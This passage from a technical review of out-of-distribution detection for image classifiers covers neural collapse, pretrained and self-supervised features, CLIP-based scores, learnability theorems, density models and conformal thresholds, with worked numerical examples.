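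Randomly varying the colours during training had inconsistent effects, and a strong version lowered accuracy on known images by 5.5 points. The missed artefacts matter in practice, since purple ink lowered the skin classifiers' accuracy by about 20 points and black ink by about 9.

### Neural collapse

Training can also remove variation within a known class. If a network is trained for long enough, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, a tendency known as neural collapse. It has four parts, usually numbered NC1 to NC4:

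- **NC1:** the features of each class gather closely around the class mean.
- **NC2:** the class means become evenly spaced, at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to each other.
- **NC3:** the weights of each class in the linear layer point in the same direction as its class mean, measured from the centre.
- **NC4:** the classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

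With three classes, the class means in NC2 form an equilateral triangle, and with four they form a regular tetrahedron. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, as seen from the centre, is −1/(K − 1).

The usual measure of NC1 compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

NC1 = (1/K) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

Here Σ_W is the average covariance of the features within a class, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse, which exists even where the ordinary inverse doesn't. Lower values of NC1 mean stronger collapse. For example, if two classes have means of −5 and 5 on a single feature and a variance of 4 within each class, the variance between the means is 25 and NC1 is (1/2) · 4/25 = 0.08. If the variance within each class shrinks to 1, NC1 falls to 0.02. The measures of NC2 and NC3 show how far the means and weights are from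 the ideal arrangement.

Collapse could help detection because tight clusters leave most of the feature space empty, which makes a novel input that lands between clusters easier to recognise. But the training loss doesn't determine where novel inputs land. In the example of cats and dogs, a network might initially keep some information about snouts because cats differ from one another. Full collapse gives all cats the same features, which may remove the snout information. Dogs can then end up with exactly the same features as cats.

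The clusters also have to be tight for new images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the ranking of detectors varies with the degree of collapse, and they note that collapse often appears on the training data but not on the test data. A Mahalanobis detector fitted to collapsed training features would then underestimate the normal spread and place new images of known classes too far from their means. They also note that when some classes are rare, their weights can merge instead of spreading out evenly.

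### Controlling the degree of collapse

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, built networks with strong neural collapse in one part and weak neural collapse in another. The main part, the encoder, feeds a smaller part called the projector, which feeds the classification layer.

An extra loss term counteracts collapse in the encoder. For each image in a training batch, it scales the features to length 1, measures the distance r to the nearest other image in the batch, and adds −log r to the loss. A distance of 0.1 adds 2.3 and a distance of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes images apart even if they belong to the same class. The projector encourages collapse instead. Its two layers have fixed weights in the evenly spaced arrangement of NC2, and it scales its output to length 1.

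Harun and colleagues trained three architectures on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the energy score on eight novel datasets. In all three architectures, the projector was more collapsed than the encoder and detected novel images better. The average FPR95 was lower with the projector than with the encoder, at 65.1% versus 87.6% in a VGG17, 69.7% versus 86.2% in a ResNet-18, and 83.2% versus 90.9% in a small ViT.

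Depth confounds this comparison, because the projector also comes later in the network. Known-class error was lower there as well (12.6% against 15.5% in the VGG17), so the projector's features may simply be more useful for classification. Depth also confounds the correlation of 0.77 that Harun and colleagues found between collapse and detection across the layers of the VGG17. The relationship is less regular across different versions of the network.

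| VGG17 version | NC1 | NC2 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 0.705 | 94.9% |
| Encoder of the new network | 2.175 | 0.603 | 87.6% |
| Projector with one layer | 0.375 | 0.649 | 87.4% |
| Projector with trainable weights | 0.498 | 0.515 | 74.0% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 0.667 | 69.7% |
| Projector without length normalisation | 0.579 | 0.538 | 68.9% |
| Full method | 0.393 | 0.490 | 65.1% |

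Fixing the projector's weights and normalising its output each strengthened collapse and improved detection, which supports the claim that collapse helps. But the one-layer projector was slightly more collapsed by NC1 than the full method and accepted 22 percentage points more of the novel images. The encoder was far less collapsed than the ordinary network and still detected novel images better. In the small ViT, the full method had a lower FPR95 than the ordinary network (83.2% against 90.2%), although it was less collapsed (NC1 of 2.75 against 2.47). In the table, detection follows NC2, which measures how evenly the class means are spaced, somewhat more closely than it follows NC1, with the wider projector as the main exception.

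The ordinary networks are also an unusually weak comparison. Accepting 94.9% of novel images at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones is no better than chance, and the ordinary ResNet-18 did worse, accepting 97.4%. One of the eight test sets, ImageNet-R, consists of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, so some of its images may show known classes that a novelty detector should accept.

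Collapse throughout the network may not be best for detection either. When Harun and colleagues left out the loss term that keeps the encoder's features apart, the projector's FPR95 rose from 65.1% to 67.5%. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that a network should keep information in its earlier layers and form tight clusters only near the output.

Harun and colleagues measured how collapse hurts a network's ability to tell novel classes apart. They trained new classifiers on the VGG17's features to sort each novel dataset's images into that dataset's classes. The average error was 41.9% with the encoder's features and 66.4% with the projector's. A system that must reject novel inputs and later learn their classes may therefore need features from two different places in the network. These experiments don't show that collapse draws novel inputs into known clusters. Li and colleagues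 did find dogs, a novel class, in the cat cluster, but they didn't measure collapse in that network.

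## Features learned from other data or without class labels

A classifier trained only on its known classes may not keep features that would reveal a novel one. One alternative is to pretrain the network on a large labelled dataset and then fine-tune it on the known classes. Another is to train it without labels, on a task built from the images themselves. A third is to compare images with the names of the known classes, using a network trained on captioned images.

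### Pretraining on a larger dataset

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned all layers of pretrained vision transformers on datasets of small images. Pretraining improved detection in this and other studies.

Li and colleagues later compared 54 ImageNet classifiers with different architectures and pretraining, using the maximum probability as the score. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost linearly with classifier accuracy up to about 75%. It varied more among the more accurate classifiers, where the choice of pretraining data mattered more.

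Pretrained networks may also need different detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried removing minor directions from the features before computing a score. Keeping the main directions of the full set of training features generally helped in convolutional networks, while keeping the main directions of the predicted class helped in fine-tuned transformers.

### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning gives a network a task that needs no human labels. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones. In another method, the network learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated.

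Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with and without its labels. They kept the features fixed and trained only a new linear layer on the known classes. The table shows results with CIFAR-100 as the known data and the maximum probability as the score. One novel dataset, iSUN, contains low-resolution scenes unlike the pretraining images. The other contains new images from 30 of the ImageNet classes used in pretraining.

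| Network and pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, iSUN | AUROC, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 73.8% | 0.738 | 0.800 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL (no labels) | 76.5% | 0.741 | 0.725 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 (no labels) | 71.9% | 0.680 | 0.492 |
| ViT-S, with labels | 75.7% | 0.752 | 0.895 |
| ViT-S, iBOT (no labels) | 78.5% | 0.788 | 0.555 |
| ViT-S, DINO (no labels) | 76.5% | 0.782 | 0.566 |

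The transformers pretrained without labels classified CIFAR-100 slightly better and did better on iSUN, but they were close to chance on the ImageNet classes. Miyai and colleagues argue that pretraining with labels gathers each ImageNet class into a tight cluster, which tends to stay outside the regions where the new linear layer is confident. Without labels, the images of a class are scattered, and some land inside those regions.

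They conclude that the pretraining is at fault, not the detectors. But their other results suggest that the features still contained the information. When they ignored the linear layer and measured the distance to the nearest known features, the AUROC was at least 0.999 for every network in the table.

That figure probably overstates how well the method recognises new classes. CIFAR images are small and must be enlarged for these networks, while ImageNet photographs are sharp, so a detector can separate the two by image quality. When the known data were full-sized photographs from Caltech-101, the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.964 with MoCo v2 features, compared with 0.854 for the maximum probability. With features from a ResNet trained with labels, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.979 and 0.975.

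### The label blindness theorem

Detectors can also work without any labels, by measuring the distance from a new image's features to the training features as a whole. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that some of these detectors are certain to fail. Their theorem uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(a) is the uncertainty about a. For example, a choice between four equally likely options has an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information I(a; b) is how much knowing b reduces that uncertainty, and it is zero if a and b are independent.

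The theorem has four conditions:

1. The input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂.
2. The answer t to the training task depends only on x₁.
3. The class label y depends only on x₂.
4. The representation z (the features) contains everything needed for the task and, subject to that, minimises the loss I(x; z) − β · I(z; t).

The first term of the loss penalises all information about the input, and the second rewards information useful for the task. Under these conditions I(y; z) = 0, which means the features contain no information about the label. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness.

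Suppose a set of photographs shows four people equally often, each equally often happy, sad, angry or surprised. The training task is to recognise the person, but the labels are the expressions. A representation that stores only the person contains 2 bits, all useful for the task. With β = 2, its loss is 2 − 2 · 2 = −2. A representation that also stores the expression contains 4 bits, only 2 of them useful for the task, so its loss is 4 − 2 · 2 = 0. Minimising the loss therefore selects the representation without the expression.

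The general proof follows the same reasoning. Every representation that is sufficient for the task has the same I(z; t), so the loss is lowest for the smallest one, which contains only the answer to the task. That answer depends only on x₁, which is independent of x₂. If z contains no information about the label, any score computed from z has the same distribution for known and novel images, so its AUROC is 0.5.

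Yang and colleagues must also account for the network being trained only on known classes. They prove that selecting images by expression leaves the mix of people unchanged, and conclude that the network remains insensitive to expressions.

This last step also assumes that the network ignores expressions it has never seen. If "surprised" is the novel class, the training loss depends only on happy, sad and angry faces. A network could give each of these faces one of four codes, depending on the person, and give every surprised face a fifth code. It would have the lowest possible training loss and would detect every surprised face. Without the assumption, failure is still likely because nothing in training favors such a solution, but it is not guaranteed.

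### Are real features minimal?

Yang and colleagues argue that minimality is a reasonable assumption because deep networks generally compress their inputs. But ordinary training losses, including SimCLR's, don't explicitly penalize extra information. Self-supervised features can also retain a great deal of information about labels that were never part of the task. In Miyai and colleagues' experiments, a linear layer on the BYOL features classified 76.5% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, more than a linear layer on the label-trained features did.

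The independence condition is also doubtful for real tasks. Two crops of the same photograph usually show the same facial expression, so recognising expressions can help SimCLR match the crops. Rotation prediction fits the theorem better, since a network can detect how a picture of a car has been rotated without identifying the car's model.

For cases where the label and the features are almost independent, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality. It gives a lower bound on the error rate e of any attempt to name the label from the features:

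H_b(e) + e · log₂(number of labels − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

Here H_b(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With four equally likely labels and 0.1 bits of information, the right side is 1.9, so e must be at least 0.58, compared with 0.75 for random guessing. The bound shows that a little information about the label doesn't help much in predicting it, but it doesn't directly limit the AUROC of a novelty detector.

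The argument supports the weaker conclusion that no training task can preserve the information needed for every possible set of labels if it compresses the input at all. Experiments would have to show whether a given task discards information needed for the labels that matter in practice.

### The adjacent test

Yang and colleagues tested this by randomly choosing 25% of a dataset's classes as novel and using the rest as known, and they repeated each experiment three times. They call the test adjacent OOD detection because the known and novel images can be almost identical apart from the label. For example, the same person may appear in both groups with different expressions. They present the test as new, but Henzinger and colleagues, among others, had already held out classes from a single dataset.

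The experiments used photographs of 196 car models, 101 kinds of food, and faces showing one of seven expressions. The self-supervised detectors used a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR or rotation prediction. They measured either the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of all training features or the distance to the nearest neighbours. Another detector used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill in hidden parts of an image. A large difference between the result and the original counts as a sign of novelty.

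CLIPN, the zero-shot detector in the comparison, needs no training on the known classes. It is a version of CLIP trained further to recognise when a description does not apply. Yang and colleagues tried three of its scores, and the table shows two of them. All figures are average AUROCs.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels, maximum probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 | 0.853 | 0.783 |
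| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 | 0.776 | 0.702 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 | 0.776 | 0.688 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.711 | 0.479 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbour | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.714 | 0.481 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 | – | – |
| Diffusion, pixel difference | 0.553 | 0.516 | 0.525 | – | – |
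| CLIPN, maximum probability | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 | – | – |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 | – | – |

The self-supervised and diffusion detectors were close to chance on faces and cars. SimCLR did clearly better than chance on food and both CIFAR datasets, which could not happen under strict label blindness. Yang and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR's classes looking more different and to SimCLR learning more of the relevant features. If so, the theorem's conditions don't hold for those datasets, but the results can't show whether independence or minimality fails. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict the labels from the SimCLR features. If it succeeded on faces, the features would contain the expression, and the poor detection would come from the distance score.

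Training the network with labels improved detection, but the detector still performed poorly, with an FPR95 of 88% on faces, 89% on cars and 81% on food.

These failures barely show up in ordinary far tests. SimCLR with the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.997 when the known images were faces and the novel ones came from CIFAR-10, and 0.981 when the known images were cars.

The theorem doesn't cover CLIPN, because CLIPN's training captions act as labels. On cars and food, CLIPN beat the network trained with labels, but it did much worse on faces. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to how closely the captions match the known classes. The caption data include photographs labelled with makes and models of car, but images captioned "angry" often show no human face, and one shows a fist. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on sample images, not a measurement of the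 overlap.

They don't recommend abandoning unlabelled detectors altogether. A medical system that only has to detect whether any disease is present, for example, can treat a new disease as a known one without harm. For other uses, they suggest adding a few labelled examples but don't establish how many a detector would need.

### Comparing images with class names

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. It was trained on 400 million captioned images so that the features of an image and those of its caption point in similar directions. To build a classifier, an engineer only has to write a sentence such as "this is a photo of a cat" for each known class and find the sentence whose features are closest to the image's.

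Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into a detector called maximum concept matching (MCM). Let s_k be the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the text features for class k. The score is

S(x) = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / (exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ))

with a temperature τ that they usually set to 1. The text features take the place of the class means in a Mahalanobis detector, so the method needs no images of the known classes.

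Here is an example with three known classes.

| Photograph | "cat" | "dog" | "truck" | Largest similarity | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.350 |
| Chair | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.337 |

The largest similarity can't distinguish the two photographs, but MCM gives the cat a higher score. Because the similarities are small compared with τ, the score is approximately (1 + s_max − s_mean)/K, as in ODIN at a high temperature. The score therefore depends on the difference between the largest similarity and the average, which is 0.05 for the cat and 0.01 for the chair.

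With ImageNet's thousand classes, applying softmax lowered the average FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7%. Softmax made no difference when the known classes were car models and the novel images showed scenes, textures and wildlife, because the FPR95 was already below 0.1%. In the adjacent test on the same car dataset, where the novel images were also cars, CLIPN's best score accepted 57% of them. The detectors differ, but most of the gap between the two car results probably comes from the choice of novel images.

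Ming and colleagues also prove that softmax cannot increase the number of missed novelties if τ is above a certain bound and a novel image is about equally similar to all the known classes except the best match. For an example with 100 classes, they estimate from plots that the bound is 0.65, so τ = 1 is high enough. But this estimate is sensitive to rounding. It uses a rounded score threshold of 0.011, and a threshold of 0.0105 would raise the bound to 1.25. The measured improvement is therefore better evidence for softmax than the theorem.

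The next table compares MCM with detectors trained on ImageNet images, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Network and score | Training on ImageNet | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, fine-tuned following Fort and colleagues | All layers | 0.890 | 43.7% |
| CLIP-B, MCM | None | 0.908 | 42.7% |
| CLIP-L, MCM | None | 0.915 | 38.2% |
| CLIP-L, maximum probability | Linear layer | 0.857 | 53.7% |
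| CLIP-L, energy score | Linear layer | 0.935 | 29.4% |

Ming and colleagues say that MCM outperforms methods that require training, but the energy score did better than MCM after they trained a linear layer on the same CLIP features. Still, MCM is competitive without any known-class images. Its results also depend on how the sentences are worded. Averaging five versions, such as "a blurry photo of a cat", lowered the FPR95 of the larger network from 38.2% to 35.2%.

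Without training on the known data, a detector can also avoid relying on misleading cues in it. On Waterbirds, where backgrounds are correlated with the type of bird, MCM accepted 5.9% of novel images, while the maximum probability accepted 39.6% after Ming and colleagues trained a linear layer on the bird photographs. The Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features accepted the fewest, 2.2%, although it had done much worse than MCM on ImageNet.

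### Adding names for novel inputs

MCM compares an image only with known classes, so it can't use the fact that the chair matches the word "chair" better than it matches the name of any known class. Fort and colleagues had added names of possible novel classes, but Ming and colleagues object that an engineer usually doesn't know what these will be.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, get around this by taking a very large number of words from existing word databases. These negative labels are unlikely to describe a known class, and with enough of them, one may match whatever novel input arrives. The basic score is the known classes' share of the softmax total:

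S(x) = (sum of exp(s/τ) over known classes) / (the same sum over known classes and negative labels)

Suppose the negative labels are "chair" and "guitar", and τ is 0.01. The cat photograph has similarities of 0.18 and 0.17 to them, which gives it a score of 0.9995. The chair photograph has similarities of 0.30 and 0.24, which gives it a score of 0.03. Without "chair" in the list, the chair photograph's score would rise to 0.92, so the method depends on having a negative label close to the novel object.

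Jiang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results at the time on several benchmarks, with several vision-language models. Choosing words far from the known classes makes false warnings less likely, but those words may also be less useful for detecting novel classes that resemble the known ones. If "dog" is a known class, a rule that excludes similar words might exclude "wolf", the word most likely to help detect a wolf as novel.

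*NegAS* (2026) applies negative labels to object detection, where a network finds and labels each object in a picture. A language model proposes candidate words, and the method keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the known class names. This rule can keep a word that means almost the same as a known class. If the known classes are "dog" and "truck", "puppy" might have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to them, and "chair" 0.3 and 0.3. The method would keep "puppy" before "chair" because its minimum is lower. Keeping the words with the lowest maximum similarity would avoid this.

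The layer averaging that Meza De la Jara and colleagues proposed in 2025 also improves CLIP's scores, and it needs no extra words.

### Novel to the classifier or to the network?

When a network is trained from scratch, a class missing from the training labels is usually missing from the training images too. With pretraining, the network may already have been trained on images of that class. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may use features from a network pretrained on thousands of captioned images of wolves. Ming and colleagues define novelty by the list of known classes, regardless of what was in the pretraining data. That is the right definition for deciding whether the classifier can give a correct answer, but a good result on a test that uses it doesn't show that the detector would recognise something absent from the pretraining data.

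ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that many researchers use for pretraining. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K have therefore already been trained on the novel classes, with labels. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 54 classifiers, the AUROC was much higher for these networks, while their accuracy on the known classes was nearly the same.

Seeing a novel class during pretraining doesn't always help a network detect it later. In Miyai and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained without labels did worst on the classes they had already seen, and so did CLIP. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and a linear layer as the classifier, the AUROC on ImageNet classes was 0.68 for CLIP and 0.93 for a transformer pretrained with labels. Exposure seems to help most when the network learned to separate the novel class from the known ones during pretraining.

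Some inputs will belong to classes that are in neither the pretraining data nor the list of known classes. Yang and colleagues point out, for example, that a dataset of diseases collected today can't include future ones. Estimating performance on such inputs requires test classes that are also missing from both, but it is hard to check that a class is missing from the pretraining data when the network was trained on images from across the internet.

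### What scaling changes

Larger networks and more pretraining data improve detection. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that the maximum logit wrongly accepted 80.4% of novel images with a ResNet-50, 68.5% with a large CLIP network and 44.8% with the largest version of DINOv2, a self-supervised network trained on internet-scale data. These networks differ in architecture and training data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. DINOv2 may also have seen many of the novel classes during pretraining.

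Li and colleagues studied scaling more closely, using 12 networks. They compared the best of six detectors with their oracle, which is trained on labelled novel images. The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell only slowly as the networks grew, which suggests that the features gained little information for separating these classes.

At every network size, the best detector performed much worse than the oracle. Much of the gap again disappeared when Li and colleagues used the novel images to select directions for the Mahalanobis distance, so the larger networks also contained useful information that the detectors did not use.

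## What can be proved and how to set the threshold

Every detector in the earlier sections failed on some combination of data and classifier. Learning theorists study whether a better algorithm could avoid such failures, or whether every algorithm must fail without some knowledge of the novel inputs. Their results also matter for choosing a threshold, because an engineer can guarantee only some error rates from known inputs alone.

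### When novelty detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a theory that they first published in 2022. They treat classification and rejection as a single task with K+1 possible answers. If a share α of the inputs in use is novel, the risk of a system h is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

where R_in is the average loss on known inputs and R_out the average loss on novel ones. If every mistake costs 1, R_in is the share of known inputs that the system rejects or misclassifies, and R_out is the share of missed novelties. With α = 0.1, a system that gets 6% of known inputs wrong and misses 30% of novel ones has a risk of 0.9 · 0.06 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.084.

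The algorithm sees only known examples and chooses h from a fixed set of functions, its hypothesis space. Fang and colleagues call a pair of known and novel distributions a domain. Novelty detection is learnable for a set of domains if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest risk achievable in its hypothesis space. The same number of examples must be enough for every domain in the set and every value of α, since nobody knows the share of novel inputs beforehand.

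This is possible only if

lowest R_α = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out

for every domain and every α. The known examples contain no information about α, so the algorithm has to choose the same h whether novel inputs are rare or common. That h must therefore be nearly the best on known inputs and nearly the best on novel inputs at the same time.

The condition fails when known and novel inputs overlap. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 2 and novel ones over the interval from 1 to 3, and the system accepts everything up to a limit t. With t = 2 it makes no errors on known inputs, and with t = 1 it misses no novelties, so the right side of the equation is 0. But any decision about an input between 1 and 2 is wrong for one of the two groups, so with α = 0.5 the lowest risk is 0.25. The best limit is 2 if novel inputs are rare and 1 if they are common,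 and the training data can't show which is the case.

Fang and colleagues prove that novelty detection isn't learnable for any set that contains such a domain if the hypothesis space includes a function that makes no errors on known inputs and a function, possibly a different one, that misses no novelties. For the set of all possible domains, it isn't learnable with any hypothesis space that offers more than one way of accepting and rejecting inputs. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

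A detector can still be useful even though the theorem rules out a guarantee. In the example, a limit of 2 catches half of the novel inputs and gives no false warnings.

### What has to be true for a guarantee

Novelty detection can be impossible to learn even when known and novel inputs don't overlap. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give an example in which known inputs can be any number from 0 to 1 except one, and every novel input equals that missing number. No algorithm can identify the missing number from a sample of known inputs. They show that, for the set of all domains without overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are novel. With 10% novel inputs, this bound is 0.09, compared with a risk of 0.10 for a system that accepts every input.

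One of Fang and colleagues' positive results avoids this problem with four conditions:

1. The input space has a finite volume.
2. In an equal mixture of known and novel inputs, the density lies between 1/b and b throughout that space, for some fixed number b.
3. For every domain, some function in the hypothesis space has zero risk.
4. The hypothesis space has limited flexibility, so its functions can't fit every possible labelling of a large enough set of inputs.

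The excess risk then shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

Together, the conditions limit the share of novel inputs that are missed. Suppose we choose, among the functions that make no errors on the training data, the one that accepts the smallest volume. Because the functions have limited flexibility, it will reject only a small share ε of new known inputs. Known inputs have a density of at least 2/b wherever they occur, so the wrongly rejected region has a volume of at most εb/2. The chosen function accepts no more volume than the correct one, so the wrongly accepted region is no larger than the wrongly rejected one. Novel inputs have a density of at most 2b, so the share of missed novelties is at most 2b · εb/2 = b²ε. With b = 3 and ε = 0.1%, that is 0.9%. For photographs, b would probably be so large that the limit would be useless, because real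 images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

Another positive result applies only when there is no overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues present it as theoretical support for softmax, ODIN and energy scores. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but there are about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. The network would have to be large enough to accept or reject almost any combination of them, so the result gives little support for the networks people use.

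### Letting the sample size depend on the data

Fang and colleagues require one sample size that works for every domain. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability and also define a weaker, non-uniform version, in which the number of known examples needed depends on the distribution and the algorithm may keep drawing them until it has enough.

Suppose novel inputs are always further than a known distance τ from every known input. An algorithm that accepts an input only if it is within τ of a training example will then never miss a novelty. It may still give false warnings on known inputs, but it can measure how often this happens on fresh known examples and stop collecting training examples when the rate is low enough.

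If known inputs fall equally often into 10 small clusters, about 0.5% of new inputs fall in clusters not seen in 50 examples. With 1,000 clusters, that share is 95%, and reducing it to 0.5% takes about 5,300 examples. Because the number of clusters has no upper limit, no single sample size is enough for every distribution, although each distribution has a size that is enough. If the known inputs also lie in a region of limited diameter, only a limited number of separate clusters fit in it, so one sample size is enough for all such distributions.

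The table shows Garov and Chaudhuri's main results. In the smooth case, there is a known limit on how quickly the density of novel inputs can change from place to place. This density is zero at every known input, so it must be low nearby, and a small enough ball around each training example contains few novel inputs.

| Assumption | Sample size may depend on the distribution | One sample size for all |
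|---|---|---|
| No overlap | not learnable | not learnable |
| A known gap τ | learnable | only if the known region has limited diameter |
| No overlap, smooth density of known or novel inputs | learnable | only if the known region has limited diameter |
| No overlap, continuous known distribution on a convex region | learnable | not learnable |

The smooth case is the most relevant to novel classes close to the known ones, because it requires no gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that ordinary benchmarks may have favourable properties of this sort, which would explain why detectors work better in practice than the negative theorems imply.

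These results still require more than an engineer usually has. Nobody can measure τ without novel inputs, and the number of examples needed grows very fast with the number of dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a cube with sides of 10τ contains 10²⁰ cubes with sides of τ, and images have thousands of dimensions. Measuring distances between a classifier's features reduces the number of dimensions, but the classifier may have removed the gap, as Li and colleagues' three-class network did between cats and dogs. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the classifier as well as the data.

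### Can a model of the inputs replace the classifier?

A generative model can estimate the density p(x) of the known inputs without using class labels, so it isn't trained to keep only the properties that help separate the known classes. A natural detector rejects inputs where p(x) is low.

But the ideal rule also needs the density q(x) of the novel inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is novel is

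α q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x))

which depends on x only through the ratio q(x)/p(x). In an example from Li and colleagues, known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio q/p is then exp(2x − 2).

| Input | Known density p | Low-density rule | Ratio q/p | Ideal rule for α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | reject | 0.0003 | accept |
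| 1.5 | 0.130 | accept | 2.7 | reject |

The low-density rule with a threshold of, say, 0.05 gets both inputs wrong. Its AUROC over all inputs is 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ideal rule. Li and colleagues point out that a badly wrong model can do better than the correct one. If the wrong model's bell curve is centred far to the left, its density falls steadily from left to right over the actual inputs, which gives the ideal ranking. The same model would be the worst possible choice if the novel inputs were centred on −2.

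They found a similar lack of connection in real generative models. They trained models of different sizes on photographs of faces, and the models that described faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even if the model's p(x) is exactly right, the inputs that a density threshold rejects can depend on how the inputs are recorded. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has the density 2x. A rule that rejects densities below 0.2 rejects every x below 0.1, which is 1% of known inputs. If we instead record each input as y = x², we must divide the density by the slope of x², which is 2x, so the density of y is 2x/2x = 1 everywhere. The same rule now rejects nothing, although y contains the same information as x.

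Other coordinates can reverse the ranking. With y = x⁴, the density becomes 2x/4x³ = 1/(2x²), which is lowest at x = 1, where the original density was highest. Le Lan and Dinh show that one can construct coordinates that give each point almost any density one likes. Testing whether an input's density is close to the average, instead of whether it is low, doesn't help, because every input passes that test in the uniform coordinates.

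The ratio q/p doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same number.

The choice of coordinates matters for photographs too. Image files store brightness on a curved scale, and squaring each stored value roughly converts it to the amount of light. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, this divides the density by the slope of the squaring function at each of the 3,072 values. An image whose values are all 0.25 therefore gains a factor of 3 per value, or 3³⁰⁷² in total, relative to one whose values are all 0.75. The choice of scale can thus change which image looks more unusual.

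Le Lan and Dinh's principle that an ideal detector shouldn't depend on the coordinates may be too strict, since people have reasons to prefer some descriptions of an image to others. Le Lan and Dinh accept that prior knowledge has a role, but want researchers to state it. For example, a Mahalanobis detector is a density model in coordinates learned by the classifier. A generative model of pixels avoids this dependence on the classifier but relies on pixel coordinates instead.

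Experiments had already shown that density models can fail at novelty detection. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) examines this failure and suggests that the models capture low-level pixel statistics rather than what the images show. It also notes that other measures and modified training can make generative models detect novel inputs, so the failure concerns the use of likelihood as a score and doesn't extend to everything such a model learns.

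### A guarantee against false warnings

No method can limit missed novelties without some assumption about the novel inputs, but conformal p-values limit false warnings for any score. The engineer sets aside n known inputs, without using them to train the classifier or to build the detector, and computes their scores. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design that uses related p-values, gives the formula for one new input:

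p = (1 + number of held-out scores no higher than the new score) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 held-out inputs score no higher than the new one, p = (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. The detector rejects the new input if p is at most a chosen level, such as 0.05.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new input is a known one from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing among the lowest 50. Ties can only lower this chance. In practice, the rule sets the threshold λ at the 50th lowest held-out score and rejects any input that scores below it.

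The argument requires the held-out inputs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Photographs taken at night break this condition if all the held-out ones were taken during the day, and the rate of false warnings can then be much higher than 5%. Unlike the box monitors' proposition about false warnings, the conformal guarantee doesn't require convergence and holds for any number of held-out inputs. However, it allows some false warnings.

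The guarantee does not limit how many novel inputs are missed. A score made of random numbers satisfies it, yet misses 95% of novel inputs at a level of 5%. A score that rates novel inputs as more familiar than known ones also satisfies it and misses even more.

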